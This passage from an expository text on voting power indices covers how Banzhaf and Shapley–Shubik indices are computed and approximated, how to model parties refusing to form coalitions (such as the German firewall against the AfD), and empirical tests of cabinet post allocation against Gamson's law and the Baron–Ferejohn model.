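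This is a good defence of the indices as tools for designing rules, but a weaker one when researchers use them to describe a particular parliament, whose parties and alliances they already know. Some researchers therefore change the calculation. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026), for example, gives versions of both indices that weight coalitions by how well their members fit together.

Max Albert objects to the Banzhaf index on more philosophical grounds. The index rests on the principle that possibilities are equally likely if nobody knows a reason to favour one of them, and Albert rejects that principle. Felsenthal and Machover answer that it leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities, whereas n voters can divide into yes and no in only 2^n ways. The calculation is therefore consistent, but its probabilities may still be inaccurate for any real vote.

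### Why exact calculation is hard

Checking every coalition is easy for five players but not for 50. Even finding out whether a player is a dummy can be hard. A player with weight 1 is pivotal only if some of the other players have a total weight of exactly q − 1. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

Calculating an index is harder still, because it requires counting all such coalitions instead of finding one. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, cite proofs that calculating either index is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They also cite a proof that no fast method can always estimate the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor, unless all NP problems have fast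 solutions. Such an estimate would be zero for a dummy and positive for every other player, so it would identify every dummy.

These results depend on large weights. With small whole-number weights, many coalitions have the same total, and a computer can count them together.

### Counting coalitions by total weight

The standard method is dynamic programming, which also found the best teams for the fleet with two kinds of robots. For [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], it counts the coalitions with each total weight from 0 to 4. It starts with the empty coalition and adds one player at a time. When it adds a player of weight w, the new count for each total t is the old count for t plus the old count for t − w, because a coalition either leaves the player out or includes it.

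| Players included so far | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The last row adds up to 16, the number of losing coalitions. To find the CDU/CSU's Banzhaf count, the computer removes its weight of 3 by reversing the step. Working upwards from total 0, it subtracts the corrected count for t − 3 from the count for t. This changes the row to 1, 2, 3, 4, 3. The CDU/CSU is pivotal when the others in the coalition have a total weight of 2, 3 or 4, so its count is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Removing a player with weight 2 gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and that player's count is the sum of the last two entries, 6. Removing a player with weight 1 gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, and that player's count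 is the last entry, 2.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the computer must also record the number of players in each coalition. Of the CDU/CSU's 10 coalitions, 2 have one member, 6 have two and 2 have three, which is enough to calculate the total of 48 orderings.

For a game with n players and a quota of q, the fastest methods of this kind until recently took on the order of nq steps to compute all players' Banzhaf indices and n²q steps to compute their Shapley–Shubik indices. In November 2025, Kakimura and Terai reduced these to n + q log q and nq log q. With 1,000 players and a quota of a million, computing the Banzhaf indices now takes roughly 20 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

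Part of the saving comes from running totals. In the small game, the last row of the table has the running totals 1, 3, 6, 11 and 16. Let G(t) be the number of coalitions with a total of at most t, and L(t) the number of those that do not contain a given player of weight w. Then

L(t) = G(t) − G(t − w) + G(t − 2w) − ...,

and the player's Banzhaf count is L(q − 1) − L(q − w − 1). For the CDU/CSU, L(4) is 16 − 3 = 13 and L(1) is 3, so the count is again 10. The method needs only about q/w terms for each player, and it handles players with equal weights together. It also builds the last row of the table faster. It uses logarithms to turn a long multiplication of polynomials into an addition, and then the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for multiplying polynomials quickly.

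These step counts treat each arithmetic operation as a single step, even on very large numbers. Kakimura and Terai note that the actual running time could be longer by a factor of n. The running time of their method also still depends on the size of the quota. Minimal integer weights shorten the Bundestag's table from 316 entries to 5, but they help less with the populations of EU states, which remain in the millions. A table for the EU's population quota would have nearly 300 million entries, more than twice the number of coalitions that the 27 states can form.

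The calculation can be easy even when the weights are large. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, show that the Banzhaf index, like the best division into teams, is easy to compute if the players have only a few different weights. It is also easy if every weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, as in [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1], because no two coalitions then have the same total. But the calculation is NP-hard if each weight only has to exceed the sum of those two or more places after it in descending order.

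### Estimating the indices by sampling

When exact calculation takes too long, a computer can estimate the indices by random sampling. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it shuffles the players many times and records who is pivotal each time. For the Banzhaf index, it repeatedly forms a random coalition from the other players, including each with probability one half, and checks whether the player in question would decide the result.

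*Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (2018) gives the number of samples that is enough for a chosen accuracy:

B ln(2/δ) / ε²,

where ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable probability of a larger one, and B is an upper limit for 2β′ + ε. To estimate the CDU/CSU's absolute index of 62.5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, about 46,000 samples are enough. The Greens' index of 12.5% needs about 10,000. Halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the work, but adding players does not by itself increase the number of samples. For the Shapley–Shubik index, *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2021) describes an algorithm that needs fewer samples than plain shuffling.

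Sampling limits the absolute error in a player's estimated power, not the error relative to that power, so it does not contradict the hardness proofs. A player who decides one vote in a million would probably never be pivotal in 46,000 samples and would look like a dummy.

### Votes with more than two options

In October 2026, Sarpe and colleagues extended exact calculation to plurality votes among classifiers, programs that sort items such as photographs into categories. A group of classifiers chooses the category with the most votes and breaks ties at random. The group's value is the probability that it chooses the right category, so a two-way tie that includes the right category has a value of 1/2. This is not a simple game, because a classifier that votes for the wrong category can reduce the group's value and so have negative power.

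With two categories, the absolute Banzhaf index has a short formula. If r of the n classifiers are right about an item and m are wrong, the index is

(C(n, m) + 1) / 2^n for each one that is right, and

−(C(n, r) − 1) / 2^n for each one that is wrong,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k classifiers from n. If two of three classifiers are right, each of those two has an index of 1/2 and the third has −1/4. Averaging over many items gives each classifier's overall index. With more categories, Sarpe and colleagues count groups by the number of votes for each wrong category, using polynomials much as the methods for weighted voting games do.

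In tests with two categories, the method took less than a second on the largest datasets, while sampling took up to thousands of seconds. With 150 classifiers, it was 10 to 1,000 times faster than an exact dynamic programme for a weighted voting game. The Shapley–Shubik calculation for more than two categories was much slower, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of classifiers.

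Sarpe and colleagues also used the indices to choose among 22 text prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, treating each prompt as a voter. The best results came from keeping at most 17 prompts, and choosing them by power index worked at least as well as choosing them by individual accuracy. Sarpe and colleagues gave every voter one vote, and they say that extending the method to weighted votes would not be straightforward.

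## Allowing for coalitions that will not form

The standard indices give the AfD as much power as the SPD because they do not account for the other parties' refusal to govern with it. DW's *What is the 'political firewall' against Germany's AfD?* (2026) explains that the centrist parties reject any cooperation with the AfD. Merz ruled it out again in August 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Germany’s Merz again rules out cooperation with far-right AfD party*.

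### The Bundestag without the AfD

The quota stays at 316 when the AfD is ruled out as a partner. The two remaining minimal winning coalitions are the CDU/CSU with the SPD, and the CDU/CSU with the Greens and the Left. The CDU/CSU belongs to both, so it gains a veto.

Four parties can join a coalition in 24 orders. The SPD is pivotal if it joins after the CDU/CSU but before at least one of the Greens and the Left, which happens in 6 orders. The Greens and the Left are each pivotal only if they join third and the SPD joins last, which happens in 2 orders for each party. The CDU/CSU is pivotal in the other 14. The Shapley–Shubik indices are therefore 7/12 for the CDU/CSU, 1/4 for the SPD and 1/12 each for the Greens and the Left.

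The CDU's 2018 party conference also ruled out coalitions with the Left. If the CDU/CSU keeps to that, the only minimal winning coalition is the CDU/CSU with the SPD. Each of the two then has half the power, although the CDU/CSU has 88 more seats.

The result depends on which players refuse to join which others. In the table below, a coalition wins if it contains a group whose members all accept one another and together have enough weight to win.

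| Refusals | CDU/CSU | AfD | SPD | Greens | The Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| All refuse the AfD | 58.3% | 0% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| All refuse the AfD, and the CDU/CSU refuses the Left | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All except the CDU/CSU refuse the AfD | 70.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Only the CDU/CSU and AfD refuse each other | 28.3% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

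If the CDU/CSU dropped its refusal to work with the AfD while the other parties kept theirs, its index would rise from 58% to 70% and the SPD's would fall from 25% to 12%. More than half of the SPD's bargaining power therefore comes from the CDU/CSU's refusal. If the CDU/CSU and AfD were the only parties to refuse each other, the SPD would be the strongest party, because it could govern with either.

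Refusals can also be partial. CDU-led governments in Saxony and Thuringia form majorities with the Left, according to Abendzeitung's *Merz zieht Grenzen für Kooperation mit der Linken* (2026). Shortly before the 2025 general election, a CDU motion passed with the AfD's votes. The reworked game therefore describes bargaining over a government better than it describes individual votes.

The exclusion also has less effect on a party's chance of deciding a vote. Suppose a proposal needs 316 votes, the AfD always votes no, and every other party independently votes yes or no with equal probability. The CDU/CSU's vote then decides the result 5/8 of the time and the SPD's 3/8, the same as if the AfD also voted at random.

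### Parties that commit to each other in advance

In 1977 Guillermo Owen adapted Shapley's value to players who have already formed blocs, called prior unions. His version counts only the orderings in which the members of each bloc join consecutively.

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices, has an example in which Z can win with either X or Y, but X and Y cannot win without Z. Z is pivotal whenever it does not come first, which happens in four of the six orderings. If X and Y form a bloc, the two orderings with Z between them no longer count, and Z is pivotal in two of the remaining four. Z's share of power falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while the shares of X and Y each rise from 1/6 to 1/4.

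In the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU and SPD have a coalition agreement, so they can be treated as a bloc. The other parties cannot win without them, so the bloc has all the power. The CDU/CSU is pivotal in 28 of the 48 permitted orderings and the SPD in 20, which gives them 58% and 42% of the power. The CDU/CSU has more because it has better alternative partners. For instance, if only the AfD joins before the bloc, the CDU/CSU is pivotal whether it joins before or after the SPD, because it can win with the AfD alone and the SPD cannot.

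This calculation still counts the AfD as a possible alternative partner for both. Without the AfD, the split becomes 2/3 to 1/3. The SPD's share falls because every alternative it had to the CDU/CSU included the AfD, while the CDU/CSU could still turn to the Greens and the Left.

Owen's method needs only a list of blocs, which a researcher can take from coalition agreements or electoral alliances. But it cannot represent one party's refusal to work with another, so a researcher who wants to exclude coalitions with the AfD has to do that separately.

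### Positions in a policy space

In 1989, Owen and Shapley used parties' political positions to decide the orders in which they can join a coalition. Each issue corresponds to a direction in a policy space. The parties join in order of how far they lie in that direction, and a party's index is the share of directions for which it is pivotal.

Suppose that the three parties with 49, 49 and 2 seats lie at the corners of a triangle with angles of 120, 30 and 30 degrees. Any two of them have a majority, so the pivotal party is always the one in the middle. The party at the 120-degree corner is in the middle for 120/180, or two-thirds, of all directions, and each of the others for one-sixth. The more central party therefore has more power, even if it has only 2 seats.

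If all parties lie on one line, only two orderings remain, left to right and right to left. Pitz and Ferraz, in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, take the German parties' positions from the 2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which uses a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The Left is at 1.43, the Greens at 3.24, the SPD at 3.62, the CDU/CSU at 6.14 and the AfD at 9.24. With a quota of 316, the CDU/CSU is pivotal in both orderings and has all the power. With a quota of 420, the CDU/CSU is pivotal from left to right and the SPD from right to left, so each has half the power.

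Giving one party all the power is hard to reconcile with the concessions that parties make to their partners. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) cites a criticism by Benati and Marzetti, who trace this result to the index's assumption that almost all orderings have zero probability. They proposed a more general index that allows for chance and can lie anywhere between the ordinary Shapley value and the strict spatial index.

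### Forbidden coalitions and missing links

A researcher can also list the pairs of parties that will not work together and disregard every coalition that contains such a pair. In the examples in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (2023), this reduces every voter's power, especially that of voters with large weights and of the two that refuse to work together. But in *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes*, excluding certain pairs raises some parties' Banzhaf indices in Bosnia and Herzegovina's House of Representatives.

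These findings need not conflict, because a party can be pivotal less often and still have a larger share of the total. If only coalitions without the AfD count, the CDU/CSU's Banzhaf count falls from 10 to 5, the SPD's from 6 to 3, and those of the Greens and the Left from 2 to 1 each. But the CDU/CSU's share of the total rises from 38% to 50%, because the AfD's count falls from 6 to 0.

In 1977, the economist Roger Myerson proposed a network of links between players. A coalition is connected if a chain of links within it joins all its members. The value of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the values of its connected parts, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

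Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, based the links on the parties' programmes and public statements. After the election of May 2012, the small party DIMAR had links to the left-wing SYRIZA and to both traditional governing parties, ND and PASOK. It had 6.33% of the seats but 22% of the power on this index. After the election that June, ND and PASOK could form a majority without a third party, and DIMAR lost its advantage. SYRIZA gained many seats, but its index fell.

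Choosing the links requires judgement. Koki and Leonardos linked SYRIZA to the communist KKE, although the KKE had officially rejected cooperation. They justified the link by pointing to voters moving between the two parties, which is poor evidence that the parties' leaders would govern together.

Links also allow two parties to cooperate through a third. Suppose that the CDU/CSU has no link to the Left, but the Greens have links to both. The coalition of all three is then connected, so the Myerson values are still 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, the same as if the CDU/CSU and the Left were linked. This is reasonable if the Greens can broker a deal, but not if the CDU/CSU refuses to sit in the same cabinet as the Left, which a list of forbidden pairs describes better.

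### Coalitions that are more or less likely

Pitz and Ferraz give every coalition S a cohesion score κ(S), which is higher for coalitions that are more plausible. In their version of the Shapley–Shubik index, the weight of a coalition S that player i might join is

p_i(S) = a(|S|) κ(S ∪ {i})^b / Σ_T a(|T|) κ(T ∪ {i})^b,

where a(k) = k!(n − 1 − k)!/n! is the usual Shapley–Shubik weight for a coalition of k players, and the sum covers every coalition T without player i. The player's raw score is the total weight of the coalitions for which it is pivotal. Dividing each raw score by the sum of all of them gives indices that add up to 1. The Banzhaf version leaves out a(k).

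The exponent b determines how much cohesion matters. If b is 0, every coalition that can form has its usual weight. Doubling a coalition's cohesion doubles its weight relative to others if b is 1, and quadruples it if b is 2. In a three-party example, Pitz and Ferraz show that the power of an isolated party with 45% of the seats falls from a third towards zero as b rises.

They derive the formula from a list of axioms and verify the proofs in Lean, a proof checker. But they acknowledge that one axiom already assumes a power of κ, and that the axioms do not determine b, for which they use 1 as a natural benchmark.

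For the Bundestag, Pitz and Ferraz set κ(S) = 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the coalition's leftmost and rightmost members. The CDU/CSU and SPD are 2.52 points apart, so their cohesion is 1/3.52, or 0.28. For the CDU/CSU and AfD it is 0.24. To model the firewall, they set the cohesion of every coalition between the AfD and another party to zero. With b = 1, the results are:

| Party | Position | Distance only | AfD excluded |
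|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 6.14 | 43.6% | 54.5% |
| AfD | 9.24 | 22.2% | 0% |
| SPD | 3.62 | 22.9% | 31.9% |
| Greens | 3.24 | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| The Left | 1.43 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Almost all of the difference between the AfD and the SPD comes from the firewall, which Pitz and Ferraz add by hand, and very little comes from distance.

With the AfD excluded and b = 0, the formula gives the CDU/CSU 52% and the SPD 30%, whereas the ordinary four-party game gives them 58% and 25%. The results differ because the formula keeps the weights for a five-player game, which here has the same effect as scaling up the four parties' original indices until they total 100%. The formula therefore leaves out the extra power that the CDU/CSU gains from its new veto.

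The Left also scores higher than the Greens, which is odd because both are pivotal only in the same coalition with the CDU/CSU. The formula compares that coalition with each party's other possible coalitions. The Greens are close to the SPD and so have more cohesive alternatives, which makes the coalition in which they are pivotal a smaller part of their total.

In the French National Assembly elected in 2024, the effect of an exclusion depends on who counts as a player. The main groups are the left-wing alliance NFP with 195 seats, the centrist Ensemble with 162, the far-right RN with 139 and the conservative LR with 49. The model treats the other 32 members as a single player. A majority requires 289 seats. If the RN and NFP are both excluded, the rest have 243, so no coalition can win and every power index is zero. France still had governments, because a French cabinet can take office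 without a vote of confidence.

Pitz and Ferraz then divide the NFP into the radical-left LFI and a more moderate group of Socialists, Greens and Communists. With b = 1, the indices become:

| Group | Seats | Distance only | RN excluded | RN and LFI excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFI | 71 | 6.1% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Moderate left | 124 | 19.5% | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| Ensemble | 162 | 31.9% | 41.3% | 35.9% |
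| LR | 49 | 5.9% | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| RN | 139 | 30.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Others | 32 | 6.4% | 10.2% | 14.5% |

A majority without the RN and LFI is now possible. Pitz and Ferraz describe the moderate left and Ensemble as its core, but these two groups have 286 seats and need at least three more votes, which either LR or the others can supply. The 14.5% for the others therefore depends on treating them as one disciplined party, which is doubtful because they are a mix of unattached members and members of small groups.

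Cohesion scores require more data than a list of refusals does. Jakob Lempp and Thomas Pitz developed an earlier index of this kind in 2017. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *Power index research* suggests measuring closeness through expert ratings, surveys of party supporters or the parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that helps Germans compare parties before an election. Voting records could also be used, but they are partly circular because parties that already govern together vote alike.

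### Power or a forecast of behaviour?

Critics object that these indices combine the power that comes from the rules with a forecast of what the parties will do. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* points out that measures based on preferences implicitly assume that people vote in a particular way. If that assumption is wrong, the measure is wrong even if the seats and the quota are correct.

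German politics in 2026 shows how quickly such an assumption can become outdated. In November, the BSW and the liberal FDP, two small parties without seats in the Bundestag, abandoned the firewall within days of each other, according to DW's *Abstentions and realignment* (2026). In Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament, the BSW decided to abstain in the election of the state premier. This could let the AfD's candidate win in a third round, which requires only a simple majority. The BSW would then have helped the AfD into office without joining a coalition, and a list of allowed and forbidden pairs cannot represent that kind of help. *The fall of Germany's firewall* (Stratievski, 2026) adds that some in the CDU also want closer relations with the AfD.

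Defenders can reply that the standard indices miss changes of this kind. After the 1980 election, any two of the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP had a majority in the Bundestag, so each had a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. In 1982 the FDP left its coalition with the SPD and joined the CDU/CSU. Pitz and Ferraz represent this by moving the FDP one point to the right, which reduces the SPD's index from 28.5% to 21.8% although no seats changed hands. The positions are assumptions made with hindsight, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

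The objection is decisive for designing lasting voting rules, but much weaker for describing a particular parliament if the researcher states the assumptions openly. "If every party refuses to form a coalition with the AfD, the CDU/CSU has 58% of the power" is a conditional statement, not a forecast, and the difference between 58% and the original 40% is the effect of the refusals. Cohesion scores are harder to defend in this way because few readers can judge whether 0.28 is the right score for a coalition or 1 the right exponent.

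Both approaches treat the parties' relations as given, although parties can change them to gain power. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026) instead makes the links between parties depend on their policies and uses each party's Myerson value as its payoff. A party choosing a policy then has to consider its possible partners as well as its voters.

### Agents that cannot communicate or work together

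The same methods apply to robots and programs. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) notes that limited communication can restrict which coalitions agents are able to join. The objection about forecasts is weaker here because an engineer can measure a radio's range.

Suppose the five robots are lined up in a tunnel, with 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2 hours of battery life in that order, and each can communicate only with its neighbours. A team now needs 5 robot-hours and must form an unbroken chain. The 3-hour robot and a 2-hour robot have enough battery life together, but they cannot coordinate without the 1-hour robot between them.

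| Robot | Shapley–Shubik index without restrictions | Myerson value in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 3-hour robot | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Each 2-hour robot | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| Each 1-hour robot | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The 1-hour robots now have twice as much power as the 2-hour robots because they relay messages as well as supplying battery life. If the link between one 2-hour robot and its neighbour fails, both lose 8.3 percentage points. The other 1-hour robot's power rises to 41.7%, because no team can then succeed without it. The two losses are equal because one of the axioms that define the Myerson value is that adding or removing a link changes the values of the two players it joins by the same amount.

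Restrictions can also make the calculation easier. The best exact algorithm cited in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* goes through every connected coalition. Fifty robots linked in a line have only 1,275 connected coalitions, compared with more than a thousand trillion if every robot is linked directly to every other. For dense networks, the paper studies random sampling instead.

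Limited links between agents also affect how they can divide a reward. In *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013), only connected groups can reject a proposed division and leave together, so fewer groups can block it.

Communication links do not capture the restriction if two agents can exchange messages but cannot work side by side, perhaps because their sensors interfere. In Myerson's model, a third agent could connect them, as with the CDU/CSU and the Left, but the two would still be unable to work together. The engineer should then forbid every team that contains both, even if adding an agent can then make a winning team lose.

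## Testing the model on coalition governments and in the laboratory

Since the 1970s, political scientists have compared each party's share of ministerial posts in European coalition governments with its seats and its voting weight. Voting weight helps to predict which parties enter a government, but seats are a better predictor of how the posts are divided.

### Two predictions for the German cabinet

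In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson suggested that the members of a coalition divide the rewards in proportion to the resources each brings. Political scientists usually measure these resources in seats. Cabinets have followed the rule so closely that it became known as Gamson's law. The CDU/CSU and SPD have 208 and 120 seats, so under the law they would get 63% and 37% of the cabinet posts.

The main rival is a bargaining model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen party, the formateur, proposes a coalition and a division of the posts. If enough parties accept, the game ends. If not, a formateur is again chosen at random. A party accepts any offer at least as good as what it can expect from another round, so the formateur offers its partners exactly that much and keeps the rest.

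In *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (2003; journal version 2005), Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues apply this model to parties with different weights. They argue that competition makes the share a partner can demand proportional to its minimal integer weight. In the Bundestag's game, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], the CDU/CSU needs 2 more units to win, which it can get from either the SPD or the Greens and the Left together. If the SPD asked for more than those two parties combined, the CDU/CSU would choose them instead.

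Let W be the total weight of all parties and w the formateur's own weight. Let c be the price of weight, so that a partner with weight w_i receives c·w_i/W of the posts. If W is odd and all minimal winning coalitions weigh the same, each of them weighs (W + 1)/2. The formateur's partners then weigh (W + 1)/2 − w, and the formateur keeps

1 − (c/W) × [(W + 1)/2 − w] = 1 − c(W + 1)/(2W) + c·w/W.

In the simplest version of the model, c is 1, so a partner receives exactly its share of the total weight. The total weight in the Bundestag is 9, so the SPD would receive 2/9 of the posts and the CDU/CSU would keep 1 − 5/9 + 3/9 = 7/9. If the SPD had been the formateur, it would have kept 6/9 and given the CDU/CSU 3/9. Either party therefore gains 4/9 of the cabinet by being the formateur.

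The formula can also represent a version of Gamson's law that uses weights instead of seats. If c is 2W/(W + 1), which is nearly 2 in a large game, the formateur has no advantage, and the CDU/CSU and SPD divide the posts 3 to 2.

When the cabinet took office in May 2025, it had 18 members including the chancellor, 11 from the CDU/CSU and 7 from the SPD.

| | CDU/CSU | SPD | Posts out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
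| In proportion to seats | 63% | 37% | 11.4 and 6.6 |
| In proportion to minimal integer weights | 60% | 40% | 10.8 and 7.2 |
| Baron–Ferejohn, c = 1, CDU/CSU as formateur | 78% | 22% | 14 and 4 |
| Actual cabinet | 61% | 39% | 11 and 7 |

Both proportional rules round to the actual result, so this cabinet provides no evidence about whether seats or weights matter. The result is far from the Baron–Ferejohn prediction. The chancellorship would have to be worth 14.5 other ministries for the CDU/CSU's share to reach the predicted 78%.

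Because the other parties refuse to govern with the AfD, the CDU/CSU has a veto, which changes the model's prediction but does not clearly make it more accurate. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, a single veto player gets almost all the posts if the parties are patient, because it can always wait for a partner that will accept fewer. If the CDU/CSU also rules out the Left, the SPD gains a veto too. Two patient parties that need each other divide the posts in proportion to their chances of being the formateur. If those chances are proportional to seats, the CDU/CSU gets 63 percent of the posts and the SPD 37 percent, the same as under Gamson's law. A single cabinet is therefore a poor test, since the model's prediction depends heavily on which coalitions the parties would have considered.

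### Which coalitions the model expects

A price of 1 is not always consistent with the model. In *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, Montero assumes that each party's chance of being the formateur is proportional to its weight. She finds that expected payoffs are then proportional to weights if and only if probabilities can be assigned to the winning coalitions with the lowest total weight so that every party is equally likely to be in the government. Otherwise, some parties are in too much demand at that price and others in too little.

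The Bundestag meets the condition, but only with these probabilities:

| Coalition | Probability |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, Greens, Left | 3/9 |
| AfD, SPD, Greens | 2/9 |
| AfD, SPD, Left | 2/9 |
| CDU/CSU, SPD | 1/9 |
| CDU/CSU, AfD | 1/9 |

Each party is in the government 5/9 of the time. The SPD, for example, is the formateur 2/9 of the time and a partner 3/9 of the time. Its expected payoff is 2/9 × 6/9 + 3/9 × 2/9 = 2/9, which equals its share of the weight.

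These probabilities are a poor forecast of who governs. The coalition that actually formed is one of the two least likely, and the AfD would be in more than half of all governments. The model assumes that parties want only posts, and Ansolabehere and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out policy.

The game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] does not meet Montero's condition. The player with weight 1 can help a coalition win only if both players with weight 2 are in it, and the player with weight 3 needs one of those two to win. This makes the players with weight 2 more valuable. If the players are patient, the expected payoffs are 5/14, 4/14, 4/14 and 1/14, so a player with weight 2 gets four times as much as the player with weight 1.

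Montero checked the 378 governments in Ansolabehere and colleagues' data and found that the condition held for 69% of them. It held for 19 of the 20 German governments but only 13 of the 46 Italian ones. In many of the cases where it failed, the largest parties' expected payoffs were close to their weights, and the smallest parties' payoffs were furthest from theirs. A price of 1 is therefore a reasonable approximation for large parties but not always what the model predicts.

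The model also implies that, with rare exceptions, a formateur will not include a party whose votes it does not need. In *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu report that only 143 of 329 governments in the same data were minimal winning coalitions. The rest either lacked a majority or included a party they did not need for one.

### The study of fourteen countries

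Ansolabehere and colleagues used governments from 1946 to 2001 in Australia and 13 European countries. Their 682 observations are parties in government. They estimated the equation

share of posts = constant + bonus × F + price × (w_i/W),

where F is 1 for the formateur and 0 for its partners. This equation can represent both theories, which predict different values for the price and the bonus. Because the prime minister's post is worth more than others, Ansolabehere and colleagues also ran the calculation with that post counted three times.

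| | Baron–Ferejohn prediction | Posts proportional to weight | Estimate | Estimate with prime minister counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of weight | 1 | about 2 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Formateur's bonus | about 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The price is close to the Baron–Ferejohn prediction, and the bonus is clearly above zero. In an average cabinet of 15 posts, a bonus of 0.15 means about two extra ministries. But the bonus is only a third of what the model predicts, or a little over half if the prime minister is counted three times. Under the model, a bonus of 0.15 also implies a price of about 1.55, well above the direct estimate of 1.12. Ansolabehere and colleagues tested whether the two prices are equal and rejected that hypothesis.

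The constant is a problem for both theories, because it means that parties receive about one post regardless of their weight. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that a fairness norm may guarantee every partner a ministry, or that the formateur sometimes has to give a partner more than its weight requires because a ministry cannot be split.

Their most favourable evidence comes from 36 governments in parliaments where any two of three parties could win, as in the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats. The formateur received 63% of the posts on average, close to the 67% that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts and well above the 50% that each partner would receive if posts were divided in proportion to weight.

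However, Gamson's law does not predict an even split if it uses seats. In these parliaments the largest party had 44% of the seats on average, the second had 39% and the third had 12%. The largest party led 26 of the 36 governments. If posts were divided in proportion to these averages, it would receive 53% of them with the second party as its partner and 79% with the third. An average of 63% is therefore compatible with a division by seats. Laver and colleagues plot each party's posts in three-party legislatures against its share of the government's seats, and find that formateurs received about as many posts as partners of the same size.

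### Seats against weights

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the formateur's bonus because they measured bargaining strength inaccurately, by counting seats. Some parties in Ansolabehere and colleagues' data have as much as 10% of the seats but no weight. Formateurs are also usually large parties, so a poor measure of strength can distort the estimate of their bonus.

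Their own comparison gives a reason to doubt this. Along with the formateur's bonus, a party's share of the government's seats explains 87% of the variation in posts, while its share of the total weight explains only 72%. The bonus shrinks to 0.01 when the share of the government's seats is used. Part of the difference comes from comparing a party only with its partners instead of with the whole parliament. But even a party's share of all seats in parliament explains more of the variation (78%) than its share of the weight, and using it halves the bonus to 0.07. If seats were only an inaccurate substitute for weights, they should not predict the posts better than weights do.

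In 2006 the political scientists Paul Warwick and James Druckman tested seats and weights together. Laver and colleagues reproduced the analysis with Ansolabehere and colleagues' data. The coefficient for seats was 0.94, while the coefficient for weight, 0.26, was too small to distinguish from zero. The formateur's bonus fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Warwick and Druckman also accounted for some ministries being more valuable than others, and found that payoffs remained proportional to seats.

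Ansolabehere and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the bonus only reflects the size of the largest party. When they left out every coalition that the largest party led, the bonus was still 0.14. This shows that the bonus does not depend on that party's rank, but they still used weights and did not account for differences in seats among the remaining parties.

### The prime minister's post

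Laver and colleagues raise a more basic objection to how researchers identify the formateur. In the model, chance selects the formateur before bargaining begins, but 249 of the 250 formateurs in the data were parties that eventually held the prime minister's post. The exception was Italy in 1993, when the prime minister, Carlo Ciampi, did not belong to a party. Warwick, who supplied the data, confirmed that the usual criterion for coding a party as formateur was that it held the prime minister's post.

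The prime minister's post therefore both identifies the formateur and adds to the number of posts the formateur receives. This makes some formateur bonus likely even if the rest of the cabinet follows Gamson's law exactly.

To remove this effect, Laver and colleagues subtracted the prime minister's post and ran the calculations again.

| Formateur's bonus | Prime minister's post included | Prime minister's post removed |
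|---|---|---|
| With weights only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| With weights and seats | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| With weights and seats, at most five parties | 0.09 | 0.00 |

They describe the bonus as effectively zero in all three cases, which is true of the two that include seats. With weights only, the estimate is still 0.08, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be zero. The drop of 0.07 is about what one would expect from removing one post out of 15.

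Removing the post also has a drawback. It counts the prime ministership, the most valuable post in the cabinet, as worth nothing, and so hides what a formateur gains by using its position to secure it. The calculation shows that formateurs do not receive extra ministries on top of the prime ministership, but they may still have an advantage.

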